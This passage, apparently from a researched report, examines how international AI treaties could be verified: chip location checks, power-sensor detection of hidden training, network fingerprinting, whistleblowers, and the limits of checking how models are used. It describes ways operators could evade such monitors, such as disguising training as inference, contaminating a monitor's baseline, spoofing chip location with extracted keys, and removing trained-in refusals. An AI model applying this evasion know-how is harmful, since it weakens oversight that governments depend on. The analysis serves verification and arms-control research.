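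Chips could also report their location. A server at a known place sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because its signal can't travel faster than light. But anyone who extracts the key can have a different chip send the reply. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected a secure version to take at least two more years.

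Governments could test some of these methods before they have a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using export controls as a trial, with auditors checking how exporters screen buyers and how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer. The United States already needs the cloud audits to enforce its November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies.

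### Checking what the chips did

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early scheme for checking training runs. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, and the developer would keep records of how it trained the model. Governments would monitor the chip supply so that nobody could stockpile untracked chips. Inspectors could later retrieve a snapshot and use the records to check how the developer had produced it. They could also repeat short stretches of the training to see whether they got nearly the same weights.

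*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the think tank RAND, breaks compliance into four questions: whether the declared work happened, whether it followed the rules, whether known data centres also did undeclared work, and whether there are hidden data centres. A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check, so all four questions need good answers. The paper proposes six largely independent sources of evidence: the chips' own records, devices on network cables, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence.

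Inspectors could combine this evidence to compare the work each data centre's chips could have done with the work its operator declared. Even a small error would matter, because at a site capable of 10^26 operations, a 1% error is 10^24 operations, equal to MIRI's entire ceiling.

**The chips' own records.** A chip could produce a signed certificate stating which code and data it used. This would give inspectors the most direct view of the chip's work, but hackers have repeatedly broken the security features that such certificates depend on. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw in a finished chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

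*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a device that would sit on every cable into a data centre. The device would compute a short fingerprint of all data going in or out and give the inspector only the fingerprints, which don't reveal the data. The inspector could later pick some fingerprints at random and require the operator to submit the original data to a secure facility. With 3,200 picks, the inspector would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who had misreported one record in a thousand. The device would make it difficult to smuggle out the results of hidden work, but it would not detect work whose results stayed inside. The researchers think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

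**Power sensors.** Large training runs repeat a cycle about once a second, in which the chips compute at high power and then draw less while they exchange results. Inference has no such regular cycle, so power sensors can help tell the two apart. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, one of several tests published in 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe to the power cables of a single H200 chip and distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy. They then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by 28% to 69%. The best disguise cut the detection rate to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model, but an added rule brought it back to at least 98%.

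*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used the chips' own readings instead of a probe and achieved about 98% accuracy across nine types of chip. But the operator's software supplies those readings and could fake them.

A monitor can detect hidden AI training without examples of every way to hide it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current drawn by an H200 GPU doing permitted work and had a monitor flag anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. The method depends on the first recording containing only permitted work, because an operator who secretly trains a model during that recording can cause the monitor to treat training as normal.

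Inspectors might prefer one power meter for a whole data centre to 29,000 probes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter and detected at least 96% of training runs that nobody had tried to hide. An operator who kept changing the amount of work in each cycle could hide the training in most five-minute readings, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale training, hiding it this way required 93% to 267% more compute. If the same increase applied to the run of 10^26 operations, the developer would need 56,000 to 106,000 chips instead of 29,000, and a larger site would be easier to find. The researchers have not yet tried the meter on a real data centre, and other work with a regular cycle can also trigger a detection.

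Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, but they work better when more people know about a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94% chance that at least one would report it. For a team of ten, the chance would be about 10%. Baker and colleagues expect this check to weaken as AI takes over more of the work.

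Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical instead of trying to detect them. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and restricting the connections between groups. These connections could carry text answers but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. Inspectors would need to check the cables but wouldn't need access to the code.

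| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry, site visits and cameras | Where the declared chips are | Usable within a year if governments grant access |
| Satellite images and electricity records | Undeclared sites above about 10 megawatts | Usable now |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations that many people know about | Usable now, but of unknown reliability |
| Power sensors | Whether chips are training a model | Tests on single chips and in simulation |
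| Network fingerprints | Whether declared work matches the data going in and out | Design only |
| Secure location reports from chips | Roughly where a chip is | At least two years of work, as of late 2024 |
| Certificates from chips | What code and data a chip used | Years of work, and perhaps new chips |

### Why checks on training don't settle use

A ban on using AI for weapons design applies to what people ask a trained model to do. The trillion-parameter model from the earlier theft example takes up one terabyte. Sixteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could hold it and would draw about 22 kilowatts, less than many roadside fast chargers for electric cars. MIRI's draft would let a cluster of that size operate outside monitored facilities.

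The run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. In the British government's hardest hacking test, GPT-6.2 Astra's median break-in cost $168, enough to rent 56 chip-hours at $3 each. To notice one such break-in, inspectors would have to account for a large data centre's work to within one part in a million.

Baker and colleagues restrict their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They expect the power used by smaller projects to fall within the sensors' margin of error, and they expect those projects to involve too few people for whistleblowing to be reliable.

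When a state declares a large data centre, the other side still has to work out what it is used for. Suppose an intelligence agency runs inference on 29,000 chips and admits it. A power meter would confirm that the chips were running inference, but not whether the model was translating public newspapers or sorting stolen files. Inspectors would have to read the requests, and even then they might not learn the purpose. An engineer who asks for code to simulate airflow at high speed could be working on a missile or a spacecraft.

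Scher and Thiergart set two conditions for checking whether anyone is using a model to make weapons. Inspectors must know about every running copy, and every copy must have the agreed oversight. A developer might meet the first condition by keeping the weights inside a few monitored data centres, with security strong enough to stop its own government from taking a copy. In 2024 the researchers thought this would take one to five years to develop. Inspectors can't track every copy of an open-weight model, because a weapons laboratory can download the weights. The oversight might include a filter that screens questions and answers, but inspectors would need to know that the laboratory hadn't switched it off.

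Other researchers have mostly left this problem open. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) focuses on unauthorised development and leaves detecting AI in nuclear systems or military research to future work. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, where experts can take physical measurements and compare them with objective standards. There is no comparable measurement of what someone intends to do with a model.

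Financial rules offer a partial precedent. Governments rely on banks to check their customers for money laundering, and cloud companies could check theirs similarly. But as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, some organisations own their computers and don't go through any intermediary. A weapons laboratory is likely to be one of them.

### What inspectors would learn in a classified facility

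Even a basic inspection would reveal where a laboratory keeps its computers and how many it has. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this kind of exposure when they told each other where their nuclear bases were. A record of power use could be more sensitive, because a sudden increase at an intelligence agency might show that it was preparing an operation.

Revealing the requests themselves would be much worse. An analyst's questions to a model might include the names of people under surveillance and quotes from messages that only a particular source could have supplied. A weapons engineer's questions might show which part of a missile didn't work. No agency would hand these to a rival. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that states are already reluctant to reveal the full scope of their military capabilities.

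Sensors could expose secrets too. Gargiulo and Kulp cite researchers who used physical signals from computers to recover a model's design and weights, and to reconstruct users' text. An inspector's device might also contain a hidden transmitter or a way to sabotage the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two governments agree on one simple design, scan every device, take apart a random sample and keep all the devices off the internet.

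One proposal for protecting the data is a secure computer cluster that both sides guard. The inspected country would put its models and records in, the inspector's tests would run there, and only a short result such as "pass" or "fail" would come out. This works well for large secrets. A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits, so a thousand pass-or-fail answers would reveal almost nothing about its weights. But a military secret can be as short as a yes or no, such as whether a laboratory is working on a new type of warhead, and a few well-chosen tests could reveal it.

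The inspected country also decides what to put into the cluster. A laboratory could submit its harmless requests and leave out the rest, unless inspectors had already accounted for every chip it owned. They would therefore need access to the building as well as the records.

Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites so that inspectors can enter them with less risk to military secrets. This would help with large commercial data centres and perhaps with large military ones, but not with two servers kept next to a warhead designer's desk because the work is secret.

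### Partial checks on use

Two governments could limit how much AI their laboratories and agencies use by having inspectors count chips, without reading requests to see what the AI is used for. An intelligence agency limited to 290 chips instead of 29,000 could process about a hundredth as many files with the same model. The limit would do little to restrict weapons design, where a few good answers may be enough.

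A rule could bar developers from training large models on weapons data. Baker and colleagues think this might restrict models built specifically for military use, but they warn that small models may be good enough for narrow tasks.

Narrow rules about particular machines look more promising. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes secure devices attached to AI chips that could prove a limited claim about the chips' work without revealing the rest of it. A state might use one to show that its drones require a human decision, or that a biological laboratory is analysing its data but not training a powerful model on it. Similar devices could stop DNA synthesis machines from making known dangerous sequences. Both governments would still have to trust the devices and know that no machines existed without them.

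Developers could also train models to refuse to help anyone break an international agreement. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take anywhere from one to 100 years, because they think it might be feasible for current models but extremely hard for much more capable ones. A laboratory that had a model's weights could remove the refusals with further training.

Finally, intelligence agencies can watch for results such as missile flight tests, though a cyber weapon may give no sign before the attack itself.

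### The optimists' reply

Optimists argue that more access for inspectors can make up for immature technology. Most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart list were not ready in 2024, but they thought that governments with enough political will could soon check many agreements by sending people into data centres. They expected a government that made verification a priority could have basic versions of many methods in months and sturdier ones in a few years.

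In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) is similarly encouraged by the nuclear record. He concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI treaty would be no greater than those nuclear inspectors have managed. The preparation includes developing ways to inspect chips without exposing private data, and starting with an incomplete system that governments can expand quickly when they want to. His conclusion applies mainly to AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips.

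Several imperfect checks can also make detection likely when combined. If three independent methods each have a 30% chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66%. That would be enough to deter cheating in the earlier two-country game, where complying was the better choice once the chance of detection exceeded 50%. For a large training run, power sensors, chip records and whistleblowers might together give a higher chance than 66%. For a secret laboratory with 16 chips and ten loyal employees, inspectors may have none of these three, and the other government would have to rely on its spies.

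Optimists can answer that a verified limit on training would restrict how capable the laboratory's future models could be, even if nobody saw what it asked them. This is a good argument for limiting training first, although the laboratory would keep its existing models, as it would under MIRI's draft.
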